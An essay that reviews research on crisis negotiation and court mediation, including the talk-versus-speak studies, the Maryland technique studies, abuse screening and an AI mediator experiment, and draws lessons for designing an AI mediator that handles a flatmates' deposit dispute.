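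Poorboy and Quinby (2026) looked beyond the FBI to a January 2023 competition where 22 teams from police forces, prisons and other agencies negotiated with actors playing hostage-takers. The 63 judges, each with at least ten years' experience as a negotiator, circled the listening skills they noticed, rated each team's listening from 1 to 12 and wrote comments through the day. The researchers analysed the comments and counted how often each skill came up.

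The judges commented 35 times on emotional labelling and 27 times on open-ended questions, but only four times on "I" messages. All four of those comments asked for improvement. These counts are weak evidence of what matters, since most remarks on emotional labelling only noted that it had happened. The judges' complaints are more informative. The judges praised a team's listening in general 21 times and pointed out behaviour that works against listening 42 times. One wrote that a negotiator nearly always answered demands with a no and had nothing to offer instead. Another told a team to use the skills to move forward and not "just check them off the list". The judges also commented 24 times on pace and 39 times on how well negotiators kept up a conversation, neither of which is on the standard list of eight skills. A developer who scored an AI mediator only on those eight skills would miss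 much of what these expert judges looked for.

None of this shows whether listening works, because the hostage-takers were actors and the researchers did not compare outcomes after good and bad listening. Poorboy and Quinby write that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested the effect of active listening in crisis negotiations, although police have used it since 1973. Studies of police interviews support building rapport, but an interviewer mainly wants information, while a mediator needs two people to reconsider what they will accept.

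### Asking at once

Some negotiators doubt that the stages must follow a strict sequence because they have seen people skip some. In a survey reported in CREST's article, 78% of 84 negotiators from 14 countries said they had at some point gained influence quickly without going through all the stages.

*Temporal Dynamics of Behavioural Change in Crisis Negotiation* (Van der Klok, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, tested the sequence experimentally. Participants used a video, a script and an imagination exercise to picture themselves at the edge of a bridge, contemplating suicide. They then received prewritten text messages from a negotiator, in one of two randomly assigned versions.

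In one version, the negotiator worked through empathy, rapport and trust before making a request. In a message reproduced in CREST's article, the negotiator promised support and mentioned having helped people in similar situations. In the other version, the negotiator made the request in the opening message and went through the remaining stages afterwards. In that message, the negotiator expressed fear at seeing the person on the wrong side of the fence, where they might fall by accident, and asked them to come back over so that the two could keep talking more safely. (Whether a machine could honestly send that message is a separate problem.)

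After the full sequence, 55% of participants complied, compared with 32% when the negotiator asked immediately. *Theory in practice* (2024), a conference abstract on the experiment, reports 94 participants in total. If the groups were equal in size, 26 of 47 people complied after the full sequence and 15 of 47 when asked immediately, and a simple calculation puts the true difference between about 4 and 43 percentage points. The full sequence therefore probably did better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

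A third of the people in the simulation changed their behaviour at the first message, so the strict claim is wrong there. A defender of the stairway might reply that the message conveyed care and so covered several steps at once. If so, the steps are qualities that a single message can have, and a negotiator needn't take them one at a time.

The advantage of the full sequence also has more than one possible explanation. People who received it had spent longer in the conversation before they had to decide, and the extra time alone may have made them readier to agree. The researchers varied when the request came, but they did not reorder the steps or replace them with an equally long chat about something else, so the experiment doesn't show whether empathy has to precede rapport.

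The comparison also does not show that negotiators should wait. Both groups ended with medium to high ratings of empathy, rapport and trust, and the early request did not seem to harm the relationship even when it failed. If further research confirms this, a negotiator could ask early and, after a refusal, build the relationship and ask again, which might persuade more people in total than either version did on the first try. Van der Klok rightly calls for more research on possible harm from early requests. The participants were only imagining that they stood on a bridge, so they had little reason to resent a clumsy negotiator and gave up nothing by agreeing to step back over the fence. Most of them were Dutch or German, so the result may also depend on how people in those countries react to a direct request.

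This is nevertheless one of the most useful studies for an AI mediator, because the negotiator's side consisted of prepared text messages. The early request was small, asking for one safe step and leaving everything else open, so the equivalent in a dispute would be asking two people to stop trading insults until the evening, or to let each other finish. The experiment gives some reason to try such a request early, but no reason to open with proposed terms.

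### Reading a negotiation turn by turn

Elizabeth Stokoe, Rein Ove Sikveland and Heidi Kevoe-Feldman use conversation analysis to study real negotiations. Researchers who use this method transcribe recordings in fine detail, including pauses and changes of tone. They collect every instance of a particular action, such as proposing to have a conversation, and examine what the other person does next. A reply such as "I don't want to" is direct evidence of how that person took the proposal, so the analyst doesn't need to guess from the negotiator's intention. If different wordings repeatedly get different answers, that suggests the wording may matter.

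Studying recordings has already cast doubt on some of the rules that negotiators taught one another. Laura Burns, who led negotiator training for Police Scotland, told The Psychologist that instructors used to stress "Never forget the person's name" and insist on open questions. The recordings suggested that people in crisis cared little about their names, and that a few closed questions could do no harm if they came naturally.

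A model trained on transcripts to imitate expert negotiators would learn the lines they say for other audiences along with the ones that help the person in crisis. Rupasinha points out that a police negotiator also speaks for the police. If a man jumps from a bridge and the officer never said "don't do it," his parents may sue, so the officer says it whether or not it helps.

### "Speak" and "sort"

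The team's best-known finding is that people in crisis were more likely to openly reject a negotiator's proposal to "talk" than a proposal to "speak". *Should police negotiators ask to 'talk' or 'speak' to persons in crisis?* (Sikveland and Stokoe, 2019) analysed 31 hours of recordings from 14 British cases. Negotiators used both verbs, as in "Can we talk about this?" and "I'd like to speak to you about this".

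People respond differently to "talk" and "speak", even when both words are used to make the same request. Sikveland and Stokoe found that negotiators and people in crisis both associated "talk" more strongly with judgements about dialogue itself. Someone who thinks that talking never solves anything can refuse an offer to talk on that ground, but has less to object to in an offer to speak.

Colin Harper, who used to run Police Scotland's negotiation unit, describes a siege at which a negotiator referred to "you and I speaking about what's happened" and met less resistance. Harper notes that this is only one instance. The larger study is also limited, because the negotiators chose their own words. They may have said "talk" more often in the opening minutes, when a person was refusing everything, and the same few people may account for many of the refusals. An AI mediator could find out fairly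 easily which verb works better for its own users by choosing "talk" or "speak" at random across thousands of invitations and counting the replies to each.

People in crisis also tended to resist offers of help, and some negotiators then switched from a general offer to a specific proposal. Burns encouraged officers to try "sort" in place of "help" and report back. A likely reason is that accepting help means admitting that one needs it, while two capable adults can sort something out together. If so, "Shall we sort out the deposit?" would be a better opening for Marta and Joel, the former flatmates, than "I'm here to help you both." But Burns suggested the word as an experiment, and the evidence doesn't justify treating it as more than that.

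### Challenging what someone says

Sikveland, Kevoe-Feldman and Stokoe (2018), in *Overcoming suicidal persons’ resistance using productive communicative challenges during police crisis negotiations*, found that challenging a person in crisis sometimes led to positive shifts, although guidance for negotiators generally warns against it. They studied British field recordings and American 911 calls. In the productive cases, the negotiator questioned the reasoning in the person's refusal, then built on the answer in the next turn.

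Kevoe-Feldman gives two examples in The Psychologist. A suicidal caller mentioned that his girlfriend was going to have a baby, and the call taker asked, "Isn't that a reason to not jump?" Another call taker asked a man who had spoken of his daughter how she would feel if he ended his life, and he came off the bridge. Each call taker challenged the man with something he had brought up himself and let him deal with the contradiction, rather than arguing that life in general is worth living.

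Wells describes a related tactic, the "reality check", for cases such as a robber whom police have cornered. The negotiator acknowledges that the person doesn't want to come out now, says they will have to eventually, and asks what is preventing them. People usually answer with a condition or fear that the negotiator can address, for instance that the arresting officers will beat them up. The question is a good model for mediation because the answer can help a mediator understand a refusal. If a mediator asks Joel what stops him from accepting an even split, he may reveal that he minds the money less than the suggestion that he ruined the carpet on purpose.

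The research shows that challenges can work and how successful ones unfold, but not how often they succeed, because researchers who collect productive challenges learn little about the rate of unproductive ones. That rate matters because a single bad failure in a suicide negotiation may outweigh many successes. Kevoe-Feldman argues that a caller who is already suicidal will not die because of one question. She bases this judgement on long experience of such calls, and the recordings can't prove it.

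A mediator also has to consider the other disputant. A challenge that would make Marta think in private may make her defend her position harder when Joel is watching, which is a strong reason to save challenges for separate conversations.

### A way to back down

Some of the incidents negotiators remember best ended for reasons not found on any list of skills. Rupasinha once arrived at an armed siege where local officers had spent a long time saying sensible things in a good tone, without success. The man asked if Rupasinha was the negotiator, went on talking, and soon came out. "I knew I had done nothing," Rupasinha recalls. Burns was negotiating with a woman on a closed bridge in Dundee when an ambulance needed to cross. Burns knew she cared about helping others, and asked her to step back behind the railings until it had passed, because someone's life depended on it. She stepped back and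 then walked off the bridge.

Rupasinha, who now mediates commercial and workplace disputes, thinks people who have taken an absolute position are often looking for an excuse to change their minds without losing face. At the siege, the man may have found that excuse in a newcomer he had not yet refused. Mediators face the same situation when a party has sworn never to pay more than a certain sum.

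These are anecdotes, told by people who know how the incidents ended. The local officers' patient work may have nearly persuaded the man before Rupasinha appeared, or he may simply have been tired. Still, an AI mediator could apply the idea by offering a reason to change position that does not require either person to admit having been wrong, such as new information about what carpets cost.

### Matching the kind of conversation

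Wells also uses the cylinder model, which the psychologist Paul Taylor published in 2002, to explain why some exchanges fail. The model classifies what people say by whether they are avoiding the issue, competing or cooperating, by whether their concern is identity, something practical or the relationship, and by intensity. On this account, communication succeeds when the negotiator talks about the same kind of concern as the other person, and a very agitated person can't switch to another kind until the intensity drops.

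Wells applies the scheme to two attacks. During the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, the gunman called the emergency line and declared his allegiance to Islamic State. The dispatcher asked for his name and location, and the gunman hung up. In Wells's reading, the gunman was talking about identity and the dispatcher answered with practical questions. In the 2015 siege of a Paris supermarket, a negotiator told the hostage-taker that he had wanted to die like a soldier and that the police were ready for him. The hostage-taker left the hostages, ran at the police and died, and the remaining hostages survived.

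Two cases that an expert selected and interpreted afterwards are weak evidence. An emergency dispatcher has to find out where the shooting is, and the Orlando gunman might have hung up on anyone. Wells acknowledges that a different reply might have changed nothing. The Paris negotiator was trying to draw a killer away from hostages, which is not an aim of mediation.

The scheme is more useful for noticing a mismatch. When Marta writes that Joel vanished for three weeks and Joel replies that he'll pay 200 pounds, she is talking about the relationship and he is talking about money. A crisis negotiator can match the one person they are talking to, but a mediator is talking to two people, and a message that suits one may seem irrelevant to the other. The mediator may have to acknowledge the silence to Marta and the offer to Joel before asking them to discuss either.

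### The second negotiator

Usually, one police negotiator speaks to the person in crisis while a second listens and advises, often in whispers or notes. *The backstage work negotiators do when communicating with persons in crisis* (Stokoe and Sikveland, 2019) examined these prompts in 31 hours of British recordings. Some concerned delivery, such as "sound angry", and others proposed the next move, such as "say please" or "try asking them to move". Some of the suggestions were effective, but others interrupted the conversation and put the first negotiator out of step with the person in crisis.

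Negotiators also confer during breaks. Stokoe, Sikveland and Hamann (2022), in *Preparing to talk*, found them discussing whether to talk by phone or face to face, trying out wordings on each other, predicting how the person would react, and reviewing which phrases had worked so far. Harper gives an example in The Psychologist. A man on a bridge had threatened to jump if anyone mentioned his mother again. His two negotiators withdrew and asked Harper, their team leader, whether they should drop the subject. Harper thought they shouldn't, because the threat showed how much she mattered. After they had planned how to raise it, one of them told the man, "it sounds like your Mom's really important to you", and then stayed silent. He began to talk about her, and came down fairly soon.

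The negotiators could easily have been wrong, and the case shows how much judgement may go into a single emotional label. Without the break, they would probably have followed the obvious rule and obeyed the man's demand.

An AI mediator could also have its drafts checked by another model, or by another pass of the same one, for bias or for a private remark that has slipped in. In text, unlike speech, this check can happen before anyone sees the message, so it need not disrupt the conversation as a whispered prompt did. But a checker that shares the mediator's blind spots will miss the same things. The police recordings offer no evidence on that problem, since the colleague was always another person, but they do suggest that a second opinion does not always help.

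### Errors and repairs

Every negotiator says the wrong thing at times. For *‘An Error is Feedback’*, Oostinga, Giebels and Taylor interviewed 11 Dutch police negotiators for about an hour each and sorted their errors into three types. A factual error is getting a fact wrong, such as a name. A judgement error is misreading, or failing to respect, what the other person thinks or feels. A contextual error is departing from police procedure.

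The interviewees thought that judgement errors usually do more damage than factual ones. Several added that mistakes matter most at the beginning, while the relationship is still tense, and with people who are depressed, drunk or on drugs. They also thought that a mistake can help, because it can make the negotiator seem more human and the other person's reaction shows what they care about. Some negotiators had made errors on purpose to provoke a silent person into talking. An AI mediator should not do this, since disputants who found out would have good reason to doubt everything else it told them.

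Negotiators described four ways of responding once the other person has objected:

| Response | What the negotiator does | Example for a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Agrees that the message was wrong | "You're right, it's Daniel." |
| Apologise | Says sorry and explains how it happened | "I'm sorry. I misread my notes." |
| Attribute | Puts the responsibility on someone else | "That's the name my colleague gave me." |
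| Contradict | Denies the error or blames the other person | "That's what you told me." |

The negotiators interviewed mentioned apologies most often as a way to repair a mistake, although some officers find apologizing hard and fear handing over control of the conversation. They considered contradicting the other person worthwhile only to set a boundary, for example with someone who keeps twisting their words. One interviewee cautioned against repeated apologies, saying that you don't build a good relationship "by saying sorry five times in five minutes". If the first repair fails, some negotiators return to the moment later and say that it still seems to hurt. All of them ruled out lying. One explained that police negotiators can't promise anything, so honesty is all they have to give, and they can't repair it once it is lost.

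The person in crisis may see these repairs differently. Oostinga and colleagues warn that their categories come from negotiators, and that someone in crisis might experience every error as a failure of the relationship.

The advice on apologising is relevant to language models, which can apologise without effort and as often as a user complains. It is harder to apply when there are two disputants. Suppose the mediator tells Joel that Marta accepts an even split, when she had only asked what an even split would come to. The mediator owes Marta a correction and an apology, but it also has to correct what it told Joel, who may feel he has lost 100 pounds he thought was settled.

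## Studies of what human mediators do and what follows

A crisis negotiator has one person to persuade, so recordings of crisis negotiations can't show how a remark to one disputant affects the other. Court mediation usually brings both disputants into the room. The most detailed studies placed observers in real sessions to count what mediators did, then compared the counts with how the parties felt and what they did afterwards.

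### Two studies in Maryland

Lorig Charkoudian, director of Community Mediation Maryland, designed two such studies for the state's courts. *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016) covers 270 parents in disputes over custody and visits. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (same office, 2016) covers 269 participants in 116 cases, mostly small claims and landlord-tenant disputes. Some of these sessions were settlement conferences rather than mediations. They lasted 54 minutes on average, about half as long as mediation in the custody cases.

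Two observers attended each session and sorted what people said into a fixed list of behaviours. The team surveyed the parties before and after, telephoned them some months later and checked court records after a year. Charkoudian then used factor analysis, which finds behaviours that tend to occur together, to form groups:

- Reflecting means naming the parties' feelings and the interests behind their demands.
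- Eliciting means asking the parties for solutions, summing up their ideas and asking how each would work for them.
- Offering means giving opinions or proposing the mediator's own solutions.
- Directing, a separate group only in the custody cases, combines setting rules for behaviour, explaining one party's position to the other and taking a side.

The observers also timed the mediator's private meetings with one side, known as caucuses.

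| Mediator's behaviour | Custody cases | Small claims |
|---|---|---|
| More reflecting | Fewer agreements; parents felt more heard and later reported working together better | No link to agreement; more reports that the other side took responsibility or apologised |
| More eliciting | More agreements; parents felt more heard | More agreements; less sense of pressure; fewer returns to court for enforcement |
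| More offering | No significant link to any outcome | No link at first; less satisfaction months later |
| More directing | Mediator seemed less respectful and fair; more hostile court filings | Not a separate group |
| More time in separate meetings | Mediator seemed fairer; parents felt more hopeless | More sense of pressure; less satisfaction; more returns to court for enforcement |

These results come from regressions, which compare sessions with more and less of a behaviour while holding constant other recorded differences, such as the parties' prior attitudes and whether anyone had called the police.

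### Understanding without agreement

In the custody cases, parents whose mediators reflected more became less dismissive of the other parent's view but were less likely to leave with an agreement. Reflecting doesn't include working out terms, so two parents may come to understand each other without reaching an agreement.

Charkoudian therefore tested what happens when a mediator both reflects and elicits. The model estimates the log-odds of a fuller agreement. One extra unit of eliciting adds 1.97, one extra unit of reflecting subtracts 0.79, and doing both subtracts a further 0.70:

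1.97 − 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.48

Compared with a mediator who scores zero on both eliciting and reflecting, combining the two multiplies the odds by about 1.6 (e^0.48), while eliciting alone multiplies them by about 7. The case for adding reflecting therefore has to rest on its other benefits, although the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts calls the combination promising. Among cases that settled, for instance, more reflecting was associated with agreements more closely tailored to the family, which included the children's names and the particular holidays they would spend with each parent.

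Many custody cases that were not fully settled in mediation were settled later. Mediation produced a full agreement in 48% of the cases, but 83% ended in a full consent order, in which the court adopts terms that both parents accept. Reflecting was not significantly linked to whether a case ended in such an order. In both studies, settling on the day of mediation was also not significantly linked to how people felt or fared months later. This is another reason not to reward an AI mediator simply for reaching a settlement.

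### Months later

In the custody study, reflecting was the only mediator behaviour significantly linked to parents' attitudes at the six-month follow-up. The study tested five measures of mediator behaviour against seven follow-up measures of attitude and experience. Two of the 35 tests were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. The team also reached only 117 of the 270 parents, and those who had left mediation feeling better able to work together were more likely to be reached. That reflecting has a long-term benefit is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak.

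In small claims cases, mediators who offered more opinions and solutions made no measurable difference at the end of the session. Three to six months later, their participants were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to say that they had changed their approach to conflict. Again, the team reached fewer than half of the participants.

Directing, a group of mediator behaviours that included taking sides, telling people how to behave and explaining one person's position to the other, was associated with more contempt motions and other adversarial filings in the year after custody mediation. The last of these behaviours is the closest to what an AI mediator does when it relays messages. But because explaining made up only about 1% of what the mediators did and was grouped with the other behaviours, the study can't show whether plain relaying does any harm.

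The results for separate meetings are also hard to apply to AI mediators. The human mediators spent on average 2% of their time in these meetings in custody cases and 8% in small claims, whereas an AI mediator that talks to each person in a private chat might spend most of its time that way. Parties who had more private time tended to see the mediator as fairer in the custody study, but in the small claims study they tended to feel that the mediator had controlled the outcome. Neither study found that private time improved the parties' confidence in dealing with each other, or that it was linked to reaching agreement.

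### Did the techniques cause the results?

Mediators choose techniques partly in response to how a session is going. In *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*, Wissler (2017) gives the example of hostile disputants. Their hostility may lead a mediator to separate them, and it may also make them less likely to settle, so separate meetings would look harmful even if they had no effect.

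The Maryland team tried to deal with this by controlling for the parties' attitudes and behaviour. That helps, but the mediator partly shapes what people say in a session. If reflecting makes parents less accusatory, and this helps them settle, controlling for accusations removes that benefit from the estimated effect of reflecting.

The link between eliciting and agreement is partly built into the measure. One of the main codes in the eliciting score, "summarize solutions", covers summarizing terms that the parties have already accepted, and even handing them a written agreement. A session that succeeds for any reason will therefore tend to score higher on eliciting. The scores also depend on each behaviour's share of everything the mediator did, so closing summaries reduce the share for reflecting. This may be one reason reflecting seemed to go with fewer agreements.

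This problem is less serious for some of the other findings on eliciting. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts controlled for whether people had reached agreement when it compared how much pressure they felt and how often they returned to court. These results are stronger evidence for asking disputants for their own ideas than the agreement rate is.

Some of the apparent effects of techniques may be effects of particular mediators. A few people conducted many of the custody sessions, and the reflecting score used for the immediate results depended partly on whether a mediator identified with a school called inclusive mediation. If those mediators were also warmer or more skilled, the effects of their warmth or skill would look like effects of reflecting. In small claims, people who shared a race with at least one mediator more often said that the two sides had listened to and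 understood each other, even after the analysis controlled for technique.

The observers also recorded whether a mediator named a feeling, but not whether the mediator named it correctly. "It sounds like you feel worried when the children go hiking with Mike" counted the same whether the parent was worried or furious. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how much harm an inaccurate reflection does.

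Random assignment of techniques would deal with most of these problems. The Supreme Court of Ohio's (2018) slides on Wissler's review list it among the kinds of access researchers need. Courts have come closer to randomising mediation as a whole. *What Difference Does ADR Make*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, compared Maryland small-claims litigants who used mediation or a settlement conference with those who went to trial. The first group had better attitudes to each other afterwards, and cases that settled were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year.

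*Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* summarizes Charkoudian (2016) and reports that mediation was offered at random. That makes it fair to compare everyone who received an offer with everyone who did not. A comparison based on the cases that settled could still be biased, because people who can agree in an hour may also be more likely to pay what they promised.

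### Forty-seven studies

An American Bar Association task force commissioned the review, with Wissler as principal author, to find out which mediator actions work. Task force members identified 91 articles and reports and kept 47 studies that linked a mediator's actions to a result. Thirty-nine studies covered only mediation. The other eight covered related processes, such as settlement conferences with a judge, either alone or alongside mediation. The disputes ranged from divorces to collective bargaining, and five studies used simulations.

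| Mediator's action | Settlement | Disputants' views and relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing or directing | Usually more or no effect, sometimes less | No effect or worse in nearly all studies |
| Recommending terms, suggesting options or evaluating the case | Usually more or no effect | Better, worse or no effect |
| Eliciting disputants' own solutions | Usually more | Better or no effect |
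| Giving attention to emotions and relationships | Usually more or no effect | Better or no effect |
| Building trust, showing empathy or structuring the agenda | Usually more or no effect | Usually better or no effect |
| Separate meetings before mediation | More if meant to build trust; less or no effect if meant to sell a proposal | Less later conflict if meant to build trust; more or no effect if meant to sell a proposal |
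| Separate meetings during mediation | More in labour disputes, no effect elsewhere | Usually worse or no effect |

No type of mediator action had the same effect in every study, and for most combinations of action and outcome, at least half of the studies found no effect. Wissler warns against claiming that "the research shows" any technique to be "best practice". Summarising and reframing, which language models do easily, had mixed effects on settlement, including negative ones.

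The review counts findings instead of pooling effect sizes, so a small study that could easily have missed a benefit counts as showing no effect. The review is also not a fully independent check on the Maryland results. Its findings on consent orders and personalised agreements closely match them, and few other researchers have measured these outcomes. Eliciting has the best record, with no reported negative effects, but fewer studies tested it than tested evaluation or pressure, and some of the eliciting studies may share Maryland's coding problem.

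In the row on meetings before mediation, private meetings were associated with more settlement when the mediator used them to build trust, and with less settlement or no increase when the mediator used them to get proposals accepted. An AI mediator that interviews each person first should therefore probably spend its first conversation with Marta on what happened and what she cares about, and leave Joel's offer for later.

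All 47 studies took place in person, so none shows how these actions work in writing, where disputants can reread a clumsy sentence and can't hear the tone.

### Explaining neutrality

People have to agree to mediation before any technique can help them, and many callers to mediation services do not. In *Overcoming barriers to mediation in intake calls to services*, Elizabeth Stokoe (2013) analysed calls from people in disputes with neighbours. She explains that services need to turn enough callers into clients to keep their funding, but do not train mediators for these calls.

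Callers often rejected mediation when the mediator explained that it was impartial, probably because someone who rings about a neighbour's noise wants help against the neighbour, and a promise not to take sides sounds like a refusal to help. According to Stokoe, the mediators who did better described the process more effectively and expressed empathy or affiliation with the caller. The UK Ministry of Justice later used Stokoe's findings about which descriptions kept callers interested to change how it explained mediation in a national campaign.

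The wording of the invitation may matter too. *Dealing with resistance in initial intake and inquiry calls to mediation* (Sikveland and Stokoe, 2016) found that callers agreed more strongly when asked whether they would be "willing" to mediate than when asked in other words. The question may work because saying yes lets a caller show that they are the reasonable one. As with "talk" and "speak", though, the mediators chose their own words, so something other than the wording may explain the difference.

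These findings suggest that declaring neutrality is a poor way for a mediator to open, but they are no reason to be less neutral. An AI mediator could instead tell Marta, "I'll ask you both what happened, and neither of you has to accept anything", which explains what impartiality means for her. Showing affiliation with Marta is riskier if Joel can also read the message, though "That sounds exhausting" does so without blaming anyone.

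People who think a mediator is biased very rarely say so during the session. *Disputing Neutrality*, by Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, analyses a small-claims session in which one party did, and which happened to be recorded on camera. An AI mediator that relied on counting complaints would therefore underestimate how often people think it is biased. It would do better to ask each person privately whether the process seems fair, although some people will hide their doubts out of politeness, even from a machine.

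### Anger in writing

Disputes between eBay buyers and sellers offer some of the best evidence on written conflict. Friedman, Anderson, Brett and colleagues (2004), in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution*, studied real disputes that went to online mediation. Disputes were less likely to settle when people expressed anger, partly because anger drew an angry reply. Brett, Olekalns, Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Sticks and Stones*, examined the language of 386 eBay disputes. Settlement was less likely when people expressed negative emotion or gave commands, and more likely when they explained what had caused the problem. Negative emotion and commands can both threaten the other person's face, meaning how they need to appear.

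These are also correlations. A buyer who was cheated has more reason to be angry, and the dispute may also be harder to settle. But the role of the angry reply suggests that a mediator could act between one person's written message and the other's answer. If Marta writes, "You wrecked it and then you hid, so pay up", the mediator could ask before passing it on whether she would rather say what she found and what it cost her. That would keep her complaint but drop the command. The choice should be hers, because silently softening the message would mislead Joel about how angry she is.

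The 2004 study also found that anger did less damage, and could even help produce a settlement, when its target was vulnerable. One likely reason is that vulnerable people sometimes give in.

### Unequal power

Suppose Marta accepts 200 pounds within minutes because she is afraid of what Joel will do if she argues. The mediator was polite to both of them, neither complained, and the case settled. Every measure described so far in this section could fail to show that she settled out of fear.

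Neutrality can make the problem worse. Blakey (2020) writes that family mediators in England and Wales are generally seen as guides who may not act against an imbalance of power between the parties. Mediators have seen a more varied group of clients since a 2012 law cut legal aid. Researchers have called for a more flexible role, but Blakey argues that the demand for neutrality has blocked that change. Mediators could distinguish between favouring a person's claim and protecting that person's ability to make it. A mediator can slow down, check privately that each side understands an offer, or suggest legal advice, all without saying who should win.

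Domestic abuse is the hardest case, because a victim may be unable to refuse anything safely. Maryland's rules keep abuse cases out of compulsory custody mediation. Even so, in 31% of the custody cases studied by the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, participants reported a past call to the police. Such a call doesn't prove abuse, but the figure suggests that an exclusion rule still leaves many worrying cases in mediation. When the police had been involved, parents who left mediation without a full agreement were less likely to reach an agreed order later.

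Exclusion only works if someone detects the abuse. *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2011) compared a mediation clinic's usual screening with a detailed questionnaire. The mediators failed to identify violence in about half of the cases in which a parent reported it on the questionnaire. One probable reason is that a general question such as "Is there any abuse?" requires people to apply a label that they may reject or fear. A question about a specific event, such as "Has he ever stopped you leaving a room?", avoids this. In 2010, Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and Applegate published a structured interview, the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns, for putting specific questions of this kind to each person separately.

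Researchers disagree about what should happen when screening indicates abuse. Opponents of mediation argue that an abuser can intimidate a victim in ways a mediator won't notice, and that a judge can impose protective terms. Supporters reply that court can be slow and hostile, and that excluding all victims from mediation takes a choice away from them.

*Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck, Applegate and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of 196 cases at a court in Washington, DC. In these cases, parents had reported high levels of violence or abuse and both were willing to mediate. The researchers assigned each case to ordinary litigation, video mediation, or shuttle mediation, in which the parents stay in separate rooms and the mediator moves between them. Parents were more satisfied with the process in mediation than in court,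 and the court cases took about twice as long to resolve. A year later, the researchers found little difference between the groups.

This is stronger evidence than the Maryland correlations, because a lottery, not the mediator, decided who would be kept apart. It also limits what we can conclude from Maryland about separate meetings. Charkoudian advised against them in custody cases because parents need to learn to work together, but when one parent is afraid of the other, safety matters more.

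The trial does not show that mediation is safe for every couple with a history of abuse. With about 65 cases in each group, it could easily have missed an increase in rare but serious violence. Its mediators were also trained staff who followed strict safety procedures, and its participants had already been carefully screened. An AI mediator that passes messages between two phones keeps the disputants apart, as shuttle mediation does, but has none of those other protections unless someone adds them.

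## Experiments with AI mediators and human disputants

An ideal test of AI mediation would randomly assign pairs of people in a real dispute to an AI mediator, a trained human mediator or no mediator. No published trial appears to have done this. The closest is Hale and Gratch (2026). *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* compared AI mediators, human mediators and no mediator in 164 invented disputes about a basketball jersey, in which only one disputant was a real person.

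### The jersey dispute

The quarrel comes from a larger project, *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), which collected thousands of disputes from people in more than 75 countries. The researchers wrote the scenario with an expert in dispute resolution, and it was meant to provoke strong emotions. A buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and says the seller sent a generic one. The seller says the listing never named a player and that all sales were final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The two participants read different versions of events, so they can sincerely disagree about the facts.

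The buyer and seller have four issues to settle: the refund (none, partial or full), the buyer's review, the seller's review, and who apologises. Before they start talking, each player divides 100 points among four goals, and their cash bonus depends on how many of those points they earn in the final deal. Hale and Gratch gave every buyer the same allocation, taken from the averages in the earlier project, but let sellers choose their own.

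| Goal | Buyer's points | Average seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a refund (buyer) or avoiding one (seller) | 57 | 39 |
| Having the other side's review removed | 16 | 30 |
| Keeping one's own review up | 14 | 16 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15 |

Suppose the two compromise on a partial refund, leave both reviews up and don't apologise. A partial refund counts as half, so the buyer scores 28.5 + 14 = 42.5 and the seller 19.5 + 16 = 35.5. If instead the seller gives a full refund, both take down their reviews and both apologise, the buyer scores 57 + 16 + 13 = 86 and the seller 30 + 15 = 45. Both do better, even though the seller refunds everything. Negotiation researchers call these improvements joint gains, which both sides get by trading what each cares about less for what each cares about more.

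Some pairs have more room for such trades than others. Hale and Gratch measure it as integrative potential:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

Here b and s are the buyer's and seller's lists of points, and the fraction measures how similar the lists are. If both spread their points the same way, IP is 0. If the buyer cares only about the refund and the seller only about the buyer's review, IP is 1 and each can have everything they want.

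### One model to watch, another to write

Human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions, which were to let the buyer and seller resolve the dispute themselves if possible and to step in if necessary. The listed reasons for stepping in were hostile language, deadlock, misunderstanding, a demand the other side could not meet, and a request for help. Both kinds of mediator could speak after any message from either side and could see how the buyer and seller had allocated their points.

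The AI mediator consisted of two models. After each message, a small, fast model (GPT-5 mini) rated the need to intervene from one to ten. A score above seven triggered a larger model (GPT-5), which wrote the mediator's message under instructions to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. Otherwise the turn passed to the other disputant. Hale and Gratch split the job to save time, but the split also lets developers test and correct the timing and wording of interventions separately.

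The AI mediator sent more messages per dispute than the humans did, 7.1 against 6.2. Language models may be quick to intervene in general. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared models' and people's judgments of when a facilitator should enter an online discussion, and the models favored stepping in much more often. In 36 cases, no human agreed with the majority of the models. In the examples the researchers examined closely, people were telling a story rather than arguing, so there was little to calm down. An instruction to intervene only "if necessary" leaves that judgment to the model.

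### Settlements and tempers

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 26 (47.3%) | 29 (58.0%) | 32 (54.2%) |
| Openings at which the mediator suggested a trade | 38% | 7% | None |
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after a mediator's message | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change at comparable moments |

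The AI group had the fewest impasses, but differences of this size would often arise by chance (p = 0.53). A standard formula gives the number of disputes that each group would need for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With impasse rates of 0.542 without a mediator and 0.473 with an AI one, detecting the difference would take 7.84 × 0.497 / 0.069² ≈ 820 disputes per group. Hale and Gratch had between 50 and 59. A trial that small can reliably detect only a difference of about 26 percentage points or more, which would roughly halve the impasse rate. Their data are compatible with anything from a 25-point reduction in the impasse rate to an 11-point increase.

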